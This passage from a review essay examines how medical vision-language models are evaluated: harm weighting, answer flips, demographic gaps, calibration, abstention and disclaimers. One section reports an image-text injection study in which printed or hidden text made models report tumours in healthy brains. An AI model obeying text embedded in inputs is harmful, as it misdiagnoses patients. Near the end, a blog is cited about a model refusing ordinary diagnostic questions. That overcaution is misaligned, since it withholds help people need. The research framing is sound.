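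Existing studies apply these ideas only partly. Radiology's Last Exam gives half points to answers close to the right diagnosis, but a close answer can still lead to the wrong treatment. Meddeb and colleagues judged harm directly, and their results show that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring it. OpenAI o1 had the second-highest accuracy of the five models but also the second-highest harm rate, above those of the less accurate Llama and Qwen. With 100 cases, some of these differences could be due to chance.

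The harm rate also counts every harmful diagnosis equally. Gemini 2.0 had 16 treatment delays and 12 other harmful errors, and Llama had 14 delays and 16 others. Gemini has the lower total if all errors count the same (28 against 30), but Llama does if a delay counts more than twice as much as any other harmful error. The gap is too small to choose between these two models, but the example shows that a ranking can depend on how errors are weighted.

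A developer should therefore not choose the weights alone, since it could pick values that favour its own product. The specialists who treat the diseases know best what each mistake leads to, and patients can best judge how an unnecessary operation compares with a delayed treatment. Both groups should set the weights for a stated intended use before anyone sees the results. They will not always agree. In the neuroradiology study, the reviewers' agreement on harm was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though they were only sorting errors into categories.

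Testers should therefore report results over a range of plausible weights and publish the full confusion matrix. A hospital that sees more infections, or takes longer to get a patient to a neurosurgeon, can then recalculate the harm from misdiagnoses for its own patients.

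## Diagnoses that change with wording, image order, hospital or patient group

Vision-language models often change their answer when a question is asked differently, which a confusion matrix doesn't show because it counts only one answer per patient. A diagnosis should stay the same when something medically irrelevant changes, such as the phrasing of the question, the order of the images or the make of the scanner. A model should also be as accurate for one group of patients as for another. Overall accuracy can hide failures of both kinds.

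### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of cases whose answer changes after an irrelevant change to the input:

flip rate = cases whose answer changes ÷ all cases.

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about 100 scans and gets 80 right. A tester rewords the question and runs the scans again.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

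Accuracy is 80% both times, but 20 of the 100 patients received a different answer the second time, so the flip rate is 20%. With accuracy fixed at 80%, the flip rate could be anything from 0% to 40%.

In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) found that MedGemma changed its diagnosis for 17 of 88 patients when they shuffled the slices of brain MRI scans. Eight correct diagnoses became wrong and nine wrong ones became correct, so the total number of correct diagnoses rose by only one.

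Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count flips differently. Some count every rephrasing separately, while others count a question as flipped if any of its rephrasings changes the answer. If each rephrasing has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer and every question has five rephrasings, the first method gives a flip rate of 5% and the second gives 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

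### Rephrased questions

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 rephrasings. GPT-4 wrote the rephrasings, and GPT-5-mini kept only those that should have the same yes/no answer as the original for any X-ray. A second model disagreed with 8.4% of a sample of these judgements, so some changes in a model's answer may be reasonable responses to a real change in meaning.

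On X-rays from a Boston hospital, the lowest flip rate was 3.3%, for a version of MedGemma that the researchers had trained to be consistent, and the highest was 36.8%, for RadFM, an older radiology model. The standard MedGemma flipped more often with 27 billion parameters (10.6%) than with 4 billion (6.7%). GPT-5-mini flipped 19.3% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 22.8%, but the researchers gave these two only the 500 questions that had caused the most flips in other models.

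The type of rephrasing mattered more than the choice between most models. Using a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed the answer in 6–8% of cases, and restructuring the sentence changed it in 10–15%. Changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" changed it in 25–35%. Some of these changes are defensible, because a radiologist might also take "any sign" as a reason to mention a doubtful shadow, but few clinicians would expect the choice between these two phrasings to decide the answer.

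Instructions about the format of the answer can have an even larger effect. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked HuatuoGPT-Vision about 432 chest X-rays that showed a nodule, a small round spot in the lung. The model detected the nodule in only one X-ray when asked for "yes" or "no" with a brief explanation, but in 79.2% of them when asked for a single word. Its false positives rose by about as much, so the single-word format made it say "yes" more often without making it better at recognising nodules.

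### The order of images and answer options

Khoramfar and colleagues studied 90 patients, half with glioblastoma and half with a brain metastasis, a tumour that has spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body. Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. Each model received the slices of one MRI scan as separate images and had to choose between the two tumours or answer "unsure". The researchers then reversed the order of the slices, named the two tumours in the opposite order in the prompt, or reworded the prompt.

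They did this with contrast MRI scans and T2-weighted scans, which are sensitive to water in tissue. The table gives the flip rate for contrast scans, followed by the rate for T2 scans.

| Model | Slices reversed | Tumour names swapped | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 14.4% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 5.6% / 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% / 21.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 3.3% / 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% / 16.7% | 14.4% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 5.6% |
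| MedGemma 27B | 23.9% / 48.9% | 59.1% / 67.8% | 19.3% / 27.8% |

MedGemma, the only medically trained model of the four, was the least stable. It changed most of its diagnoses when the tumours' names swapped places, although the scans stayed the same.

Reversing the slice order changed the diagnosis more often on T2 scans than on contrast scans in all four models. Accuracy was also lower on T2 scans (46–63%) than on contrast scans (60–80%). A likely explanation is that a trivial change can alter a model's answer when the model finds little evidence for either tumour.

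Some of the smaller flip rates may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The researchers used the setting that minimises randomness, but they do not report rerunning the unchanged input for comparison. GPT-5.4's flip rate of 5.6% represents only five patients. Ordinary variation is much less likely to explain MedGemma's 67.8%.

Reversing the slice order also led GPT-5.4 to change its answer about which side the tumour was on in 20.5% of T2 scans. The correct side stays the same, because reversing a stack doesn't alter the individual slices.

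### Text inside the image

Medical images often contain printed text, such as a letter marking the patient's left or right side. VLMs can read this text, and it can override the rest of the image. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. With clean images, the median specificity was 59%. When the images contained visible text from a radiology report, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain, a specificity of 0%.

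Text that human reviewers could not see also had a large effect, with a median false-positive rate of 84%. A defensive instruction in the prompt lowered this to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every healthy brain. A hospital therefore can't rely on a warning in the prompt or on staff checking the images. Akbasli and colleagues recommend software that treats text in images as untrusted input, records of where each image came from, and mandatory human checks of the model's answers.

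### Unfamiliar hospitals and scanners

The *PSF-Med* questions cover X-rays from Boston, Spain and Vietnam. The table gives each model's accuracy, with its flip rate in brackets.

| Source of X-rays | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | CheXOne | LLaVA-Rad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 88.3% (6.7%) | 76.7% (10.6%) | 65.4% (13.3%) | 82.9% (9.9%) |
| Spain | 59.0% (13.1%) | 55.3% (17.8%) | 61.5% (10.3%) | left out |
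| Vietnam | 57.2% (12.7%) | 57.6% (12.4%) | 47.3% (14.7%) | 83.9% (12.4%) |

The smaller MedGemma's accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points outside Boston, and its flip rate roughly doubled. LLaVA-Rad, a radiology VLM, was as accurate in Vietnam as in Boston, but the researchers left out its Spanish results because the model was strongly biased towards "yes".

These tests differed in more than the hospital. The Boston questions came from an existing question set, while the Spanish and Vietnamese questions came from disease labels and radiologists' annotations. The Spanish and Vietnamese questions may have been harder or had a different balance of "yes" and "no" answers. To isolate the effect of the hospital, a tester would need to ask about the same findings in the same proportions at each hospital.

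Scanners differ in sharpness, resolution and image processing. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 49 types of image change on non-medical benchmarks. Resizing and geometric distortion did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. Mild spatial distortions often did more harm than severe-looking changes in colour or brightness, so a technician could not judge the risk by eye. These figures do not transfer directly to medical scans, but they are a good reason to test a model on images from each hospital's own scanners and to keep monitoring it as equipment changes.

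### Consistent answers that ignore the image

A model can have a flip rate of 0% and still miss every case of a disease. Kale and Bajwa asked Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with 7 billion parameters, whether each of 864 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, which half of them did. The model answered "no" every time under all four prompts, so its answers never changed, but it missed all 432 cases. The 72-billion-parameter version found only 19 of them.

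A low flip rate is therefore reassuring only if the answers also depend on the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) checked whether each answer stayed the same across five rephrasings and whether it changed when they removed the X-ray, then used the two results to sort the answers into four groups.

| | Changes without the X-ray | Stays the same without the X-ray |
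|---|---|---|
| Same across rephrasings | "Ideal" | "Dangerous" |
| Changes with rephrasing | "Fragile" | "Worst" |

Researchers tested five versions of MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad on X-rays from Boston and Spain. LLaVA-Rad had the lowest flip rate on the Spanish X-rays, 1.5%, but 98.5% of its answers were classified as "Dangerous". Its accuracy was 82.6%, only slightly above the 81% it would have scored by answering "yes" to every question.

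Across the ten combinations of model and hospital, those with lower flip rates tended to have more "Dangerous" answers (correlation −0.89). Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because an answer that flips cannot count as "Dangerous". Comparing only the consistent answers avoids this problem. On the Boston X-rays, 25 of the original MedGemma's 56 consistent answers (45%) stayed the same without the image. This rose to 57 of 78 (73%) after the researchers trained a small part of the model to be consistent, and to 77 of 94 (82%) after they trained all its layers. Consistency training therefore seems to have made the model depend less on the X-ray.

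The names "Dangerous" and "Ideal" can mislead, however. A model that read every X-ray perfectly, but said "yes" whenever the image was missing, would still have 81% of its answers on the Spanish set labelled "Dangerous". Only a share well above that suggests a model ignores the image. MedGemma's "Ideal" answers on the Spanish set were right only 6.2% of the time, so adding the X-ray had usually changed a right answer into a wrong one.

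Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend running every test question once more without the image, which takes little extra work. Evaluators still need to consider the result alongside accuracy, because a model can give consistent answers that depend on the image but are wrong.

### Accuracy gaps between patient groups

Vohra showed that a patient's description can determine a diagnosis even when there is no image. Whether models read real images less accurately for some groups is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from chest X-ray classifiers, which give a score for each disease.

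Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 such classifiers built on nine image encoders. Within each of the two US hospitals that had recorded patients' race, no classifier showed a significant racial difference in how well it ranked X-rays with the disease above those without it (AUROC), but false alarm rates did differ. At one hospital, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest false alarm rates was significant for 107 of the 117 classifiers, and the median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other, the gap was significant for 54 classifiers, and the median was 6.

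Both results can be true because a classifier can rank patients equally well within each group and still give one group higher scores overall. If both groups share one threshold for a positive result, the group with higher scores gets fewer missed diseases but more false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary tests. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the median false-alarm rate was 28% for White patients and 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients. The classifiers detected 70% of findings in the White patients and 50% in the Hispanic or Latino patients.

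For age, however, 64 of the classifiers also ranked X-rays significantly less accurately for some groups than for others, which a new threshold cannot correct.

Even before VLMs, there was concern that AI missed disease more often in some patient groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that classifiers were more likely to wrongly label female, younger and Black patients as healthy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found the same pattern in CheXzero, a model trained by matching X-rays with their reports. The gaps between groups were larger for CheXzero than for three radiologists who read the same 666 X-rays. The racial comparison with radiologists is uncertain because Black patients make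 up only about 5% of the full collection, and the same share of the 666 would be about 36 X-rays.

Results for models that write text are more reassuring but limited. Kale and Bajwa found no significant gap by sex or age across 6,048 questions, with the same mix of diseases in every group. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.1 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. Their X-rays also came from the only one of five collections in which Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in false alarms, so the result may not hold at other hospitals.

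*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) reports no significant difference in report quality across 12 comparisons by sex, age and race. However, the average score was 1.13 for White women and 0.92 for non-White women (higher is better). This difference may be due to chance, but the non-significant result is poor evidence that the two groups receive equally good reports.

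The choice of measure can also exaggerate a gap between patient groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports AUPRC gaps of 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race for a chest X-ray model. AUPRC summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds and tends to be higher where a disease is more common. Disease rates in the data varied substantially by race, so part of the 8.7-point gap may reflect prevalence rather than how well the model reads the X-rays.

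Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, changed only the patient's stated race and sex in 286 published cases. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either the images or a written description of them. Ten of 216 comparisons by race and four of 72 by sex were statistically significant. The authors conclude that the models are biased, but they did not correct for the number of tests, and chance alone would produce about 11 and 4 significant results at the usual 5% level. The study does not rule out bias either, because it compared average accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual diagnoses change.

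### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training for consistency has had mixed results. In *PSF-Med*, training a small part of MedGemma lowered its flip rate from 6.7% to 4.2% in Boston and from 13.1% to 7.5% in Spain, and raised accuracy on the Spanish X-rays from 59.0% to 82.1%. Training all the layers lowered the Boston flip rate further, to 3.3%, but accuracy in Spain dropped to 40.0%. Both versions also gave more answers that stayed the same without the image, so developers who use this training should check for that effect.

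A more promising approach changes the model's internal calculations as it answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a recurring pattern in MedGemma's internal numbers, called a feature, that responded to how a question was phrased. Holding this feature at a fixed value reduced flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. It also made the model rely less on the text alone, which consistency training did not do. So far they have shown this in only one small model.

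Balancing the training data did not narrow the gaps between patient groups. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and the median gap in false alarms was 9.6 per 100, compared with 8.9 for encoders trained on the natural mix. They suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test this. A hospital could not easily examine thresholds with a chatbot that returns only words, because the hospital would need the probability behind each "yes".

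Changing the prompt has not reliably fixed these problems. Yang and colleagues added the patient's group to CheXzero's prompt, which narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and for normal X-rays but not for pneumonia. Horiuchi and colleagues found no significant differences when they asked models to reason step by step. This is only weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps, because the differences they found with other prompts may have been due to chance.

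Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, changed the training instead. A small classifier learns to guess the patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal vectors, and the model then learns to make those guesses harder while still writing accurate text. They report smaller gaps between groups in chest X-ray reports and in answers about skin images, along with better overall quality. To compare models, they used

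equity-scaled score = average score ÷ (1 + gap between the best and worst groups).

This score penalises a model that closes the gap by getting worse for everyone, but it can also rank a model with a wider gap higher if its average is better. A model with an average of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10 scores 0.73, while one with an average of 0.90 and a gap of 0.15 scores 0.78. Developers should therefore publish the result for each patient group as well as the combined score.

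## Confidence, refusal to answer and warnings to the user

A doctor who reads "possible tumour, but the image is unclear" will probably look again, order another scan or ask a colleague, but has less reason to do so if the answer is just "tumour". A confident wrong answer is therefore more likely than a hedged one to go unnoticed and affect the patient's treatment.

Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul saw something similar when ten readers worked through 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from ChatGPT models. In one case, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, with a persuasive explanation, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but raised the odds that they would accept wrong ones by 71%.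 More expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Readers made better decisions overall when the model's confidence was high. Confidence can therefore help a reader, provided it is higher when the model is right.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases:

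ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in band b and N is the total. Suppose that a model gives 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence and 60 of them are right. The gap in that band is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

If the same model also gives 300 diagnoses with 60% confidence and gets 57% of them right, the gap for those diagnoses is only 0.03. Its ECE is then (100 ÷ 400) × 0.30 + (300 ÷ 400) × 0.03, or about 0.10. The model is wrong in 40% of the cases where its confidence is highest, yet its ECE looks tolerable. Testers should therefore report the most confident band separately.

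A low ECE can also be useless in practice. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0, but a doctor can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check. To be useful, the confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

People are also overconfident on difficult images. Gueta's Hebrew-language article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (2026) describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. In the study, professionals' share of correct diagnoses fell to about 37% on hard X-rays, while their confidence stayed very high.

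### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask it how sure it is. This works with any chatbot, but the model writes the number the same way it writes the rest of the answer, and the number need not match its accuracy. When researchers asked 16 models to rate their confidence in radiology diagnoses, several leading commercial models gave many wrong answers with high confidence, according to The Decoder.

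A second method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. The usual formula divides the entropy of the answers (a measure of how spread out they are) by its maximum and subtracts the result from 1. With five options, 19 identical answers out of 20 give a confidence of about 0.88. But a model can make the same mistake every time and still get a high score. In Vohra's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly diagnosed melanoma without an image, and this method would have given that diagnosis a high score.

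The third method uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays by checking how well the probability of "yes" separated X-rays with a finding from those without it. The best AUROC on their main question set was 0.748, better than guessing but too weak to rely on alone.

They also compared confidence in their masking test, which covered the marked region of an image with a black box. Every model that used the images was less confident, on average, in correct answers that changed under masking than in those that stayed the same. High confidence therefore did not indicate that an answer depended on the finding. However, two radiologists judged that only 58 and 47 of the 120 boxes, respectively, covered the finding's main location, so some answers that stayed the same may still have depended on it.

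Outside medicine, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared several of these methods on questions about documents, including questions whose answers were not in the document. Two methods based on internal probabilities failed. One of them, which uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, gave high values whether or not the question could be answered. Treating low stated confidence as a refusal worked better, as did prompting the model to list the available and missing evidence before deciding whether to answer. With that prompt, models correctly declined 82.8% of the unanswerable questions but got only 46.4% of the answerable ones right.

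None of these methods is clearly best for medical images. A hospital's choice may also depend on what it can use and afford, since many commercial chatbots don't provide access to their internal probabilities and repeated runs multiply the cost of each case.

### Confident errors as models scale

Developers often improve a model's accuracy by making it larger, giving it reference material or letting it do more computation per question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these changes also reduce dangerous errors. The authors gave 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. They leave open whether the results hold for images.

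A radiologist labelled a wrong option as clinically risky if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. The researchers counted a wrong answer as "dangerous overconfidence" if it was clinically risky and the model's confidence, measured by agreement across repeated runs, was at least 0.80.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
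|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Text from one search of Radiopaedia | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Evidence report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

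The multi-step search is the clearest example of accuracy improving without safety improving. It produced more correct answers than the single search, but also more answers that were both confident and dangerous. Compared with the question alone, these dangerous answers became less common in 14 models and more common in 18. They made up about 30% of all errors with the question alone (8.0 ÷ 26.5) and about 37% with the multi-step search (8.0 ÷ 21.9).

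The clinician's explanation helped most, but the clinician wrote it knowing the correct answer, so a hospital could not reproduce this result. The result is an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but raised dangerous overconfidence by nearly half.

Confidence did little to distinguish high-risk errors from correct answers. With the question alone, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. Withholding every answer with confidence below 80% would have stopped only about a third of the high-risk errors.

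Across all models and conditions, each extra percentage point of accuracy went with 0.40 points more confidence in wrong answers. This doesn't show that size itself causes overconfidence, because the models also differed in training data and design. The type of evidence they received also explained more of the variation in dangerous overconfidence (38%) than the model family did (17%).

Voting did not solve the problem either. In eight models, taking the most common of up to 20 answers to each question reduced high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. When Wind and colleagues also combined models in groups of three, the groups did no better on average than their best member, and all three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. On some questions, nearly every model was wrong. On the worst one, all 34 were wrong, and 33 chose a high-risk option. A doctor who asked three chatbots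 for a second opinion on such a question could easily take their agreement as confirmation.

### Radiology's Last Exam 2.0

Tests that count only correct answers encourage guessing, because a wrong guess scores the same as a refusal. Radiology's Last Exam, a test from Ashoka University, changed this in version 2.0 (Renascence, *AI Radiology Confidence Calibration*, July 20, 2026). For each of the 200 cases, the model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know".

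The maximum score is 2,000, or 10 points per case. According to The Decoder, an answer given with full confidence earns 10 points if correct and loses 10 if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose two models both diagnose one case correctly but cannot diagnose another.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Correct, full confidence: +10 | Correct, full confidence: +10 |
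| Case 2 | Wrong, full confidence: −10 | "I don't know": 0 |
| Total | 0 | 10 |

On an ordinary accuracy test, both would score one out of two. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering with full confidence earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) points. This is above zero only if p is more than 0.5, so a model scores higher on average if it abstains when its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

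The effect of the middle confidence levels depends on how many points they carry. If a lower rating reduced the gain and the loss by the same proportion, a model with a 60% chance of being right would still score best by reporting full confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At a true chance of 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

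Human experts scored 988.7 on the test. The best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy but did not lead when the score took confidence into account.

Models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 138 right and 62 wrong would score 760, as would one that got 76 right and abstained on the other 124. The first would be dangerous without supervision, while the second would leave most cases to radiologists. The team therefore also publishes a "handover" index, which combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it answers and how well it passes uncertain ones to a specialist. Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on that index.

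The open-weight and medically trained models did much worse. They tried to answer nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence. Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. The models in Mayer and colleagues' study also rarely chose "Unsure" on unusual anatomy.

Newer models are changing in different directions. The Decoder reports that Meta had recently cut Muse Spark 1.1's rate of invented answers nearly in half, because the model declined to answer more often. Grok 4.5 had more knowledge than its predecessor but was also more confident in its wrong answers. Developers seem to have considerable control over how readily a model declines to answer.

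The test still requires one diagnosis, whereas a radiologist who is unsure will often list several. In a study of 21 language models on 29 written patient cases, the models were "much stronger at final diagnosis than at maintaining a broad, uncertain differential," co-author Marc Succi told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). A model that names the right disease in a test may therefore still be poor at keeping a dangerous alternative on its list of possible diagnoses.

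### Answering some cases and passing on the rest

Selective answering means a system gives a diagnosis only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. The two measures of the result are coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, and the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold should lower both.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes an example with a chest X-ray classifier that covers four diseases. The software calculates the entropy of each disease's probability p:

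H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1, its maximum, and at p = 0.95 it is about 0.29. When the entropy is above a set limit, the software leaves that finding to a radiologist. At 70% coverage, the balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate) was 25% to 36% lower than when the software answered everything. The drop was 7 to 9 percentage points, which implies a remaining error between 12% and 27%. The method also helped on X-rays from other hospitals.

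The method can't catch an error when the software assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.95. It may also save less work than the coverage suggests, because the software defers individual findings, not whole X-rays. If it deferred 30% of findings at random, a radiologist would have to check 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of X-rays for at least one of the four diseases. The true share is probably lower, since an unclear X-ray is likely to cause doubt about several diseases.

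Whether patients benefit depends on who reads the remaining cases. With coverage c, the overall error rate is

overall error = c × (error of the system on the cases it answers) + (1 − c) × (error of the people on the rest).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 findings, a model working alone would get 200 wrong. Suppose it instead answers only the 700 it is most sure of, gets 98 of them wrong, and leaves the other 300 to radiologists. If the radiologists misread 20% of those 300, the total is 98 + 60 = 158 errors. If they misread 40%, the total is 98 + 120 = 218, which is more than the model would make alone. The deferred cases tend to be the hard ones, and the Israeli study suggests that error rates on hard X-rays can be high. A trial of selective answering should therefore measure the combined errors of the model and the radiologists, along with the extra reading time.

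Refusing valid images too often, as some of Ahmed and colleagues' retrained models did, also causes problems. In a hospital, a needless refusal adds to the radiologists' workload. When a patient uses the model at home, nobody reviews the case unless the patient contacts a doctor.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

A written disclaimer may be the only warning patients receive when they upload scans to a chatbot. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou), a July 2025 preprint from a Stanford-led team, measured how often models included one. The researchers sent 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images to each VLM three times, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They also sent 500 written medical questions to language models.

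They ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years in their results refer to when each model came out. For the written questions, the share of replies with a disclaimer was 26.3% for the single model from 2022, 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For images, they report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The rates for individual models were much less uniform:

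| Model | Year | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta | 2023 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2024 | 57.2% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The headline figure of 1.05% doesn't fit these rates. A simple average for the four 2025 models is about 10%, while the same calculation for 2023 gives 20%, close to the reported 19.6%. The 1.05% may leave out Gemini, or it may be an error. Disclaimers did nearly disappear from the OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic models, but Google's models still included them often. OpenAI's rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0% in the November version.

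The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean the replies contained no caution. They also used the companies' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any standing notice on a chat website.

More accurate models included fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64 across all the images). Developers may have removed the warnings as they became more confident in their models, but newer models were more accurate and also included fewer disclaimers, so the correlation can't establish the reason. Models added disclaimers more often to images that showed serious disease. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, included one for 52% of the mammograms in the most suspicious category. So the disclaimers reflected how serious the finding was,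 which is different from how likely the model was to be wrong.

### Would more disclaimers help?

One objection is that users ignore disclaimers, as they ignore most standard notices. Sharma and colleagues did not test this, since they studied the models' replies, not patients' responses to them. Their results therefore can't show that the decline in disclaimers has harmed anyone, or that reversing it would protect patients.

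Attaching the same disclaimer to every answer does not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. It can still correct a patient's belief that a doctor has checked the reply, and it takes little effort to include, so it is worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues recommend disclaimers that adapt to the seriousness of the case and the risk of misunderstanding. Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, quotes their finding that no consistent, enforceable rule across jurisdictions requires any disclaimer. The legal effect of including one is a separate matter.

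A specific warning, covering what is uncertain and what the patient should do, would probably be more useful than a general one. For the ring-shaped brain lesion, a reply could name both abscess and tumour, explain that a diffusion-weighted image would help distinguish them, and advise urgent medical care in either case. The model can only write such a reply if it detects that the image is insufficient for a diagnosis.

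The disclaimer counts cover models only up to early 2025, and the evidence on later chatbots is mostly about refusals. In a 2026 blog post, *a plea to the llm labs let the models diagnose*, the writer describes asking leading models about difficult medical cases. Claude Fable refused to answer, while the others gave "very reasonable" lists of three possible diagnoses. The writer argues that developers should let capable models diagnose. This is one person's informal test, but the argument has some force because a refusal can keep a correct, urgent diagnosis from someone who can't see a doctor quickly.

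Claude Fable 5 also had the best confidence-weighted score on Radiology's Last Exam 2.0, which it could not have achieved by refusing every case. Its refusals may therefore depend on how the request is worded or which product the user sends it through. A model that refuses a whole category of requests avoids errors there, but it does not show the user which cases it could have diagnosed correctly.

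## The sequence of tests before clinical use

A developer can find out which cases a model diagnoses safely only by testing it, and no single test is enough. Testing a model on stored X-rays, for example, can show how often it is right, but not whether a hospital's network will deliver the right X-ray to it. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson et al., 2020) proposed evaluating medical AI in phases, like drug trials, in which researchers check safety in a few people before they study benefit in many. The analogy is limited because a developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trials.

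The steps in the table run from cheap tests that can't harm anyone to expensive ones that involve patients, so a weak product should fail early.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the intended use | Whether the product has a definite task, user and patient group | Anything about accuracy | Nobody can say what the user will do with the answer |
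| List possible failures | Which failures need their own test or safeguard | How often each failure happens | A failure could cause serious harm and the team has no way to test for it or catch it |
| Test on stored cases | Accuracy, use of the image, stability, errors on rare conditions | Performance on new patients in a working hospital | Dangerous errors exceed the limit that the team set beforehand |
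| Test at outside hospitals | Dependence on the developer's own patients, scanners and labels | Faults in the live flow of data | Any hospital of the intended kind falls below the limit |
| Run silently on live cases | Missing images, delays, accuracy on the real mix of patients | Effects on clinicians' decisions and workload | Results are clearly worse than on stored cases and the team cannot explain or fix the cause |
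| Release in stages | How clinicians use the answers, and some of the rarer errors | Very rare harms and harms that take years to appear | A serious error passes every safeguard and affects treatment |
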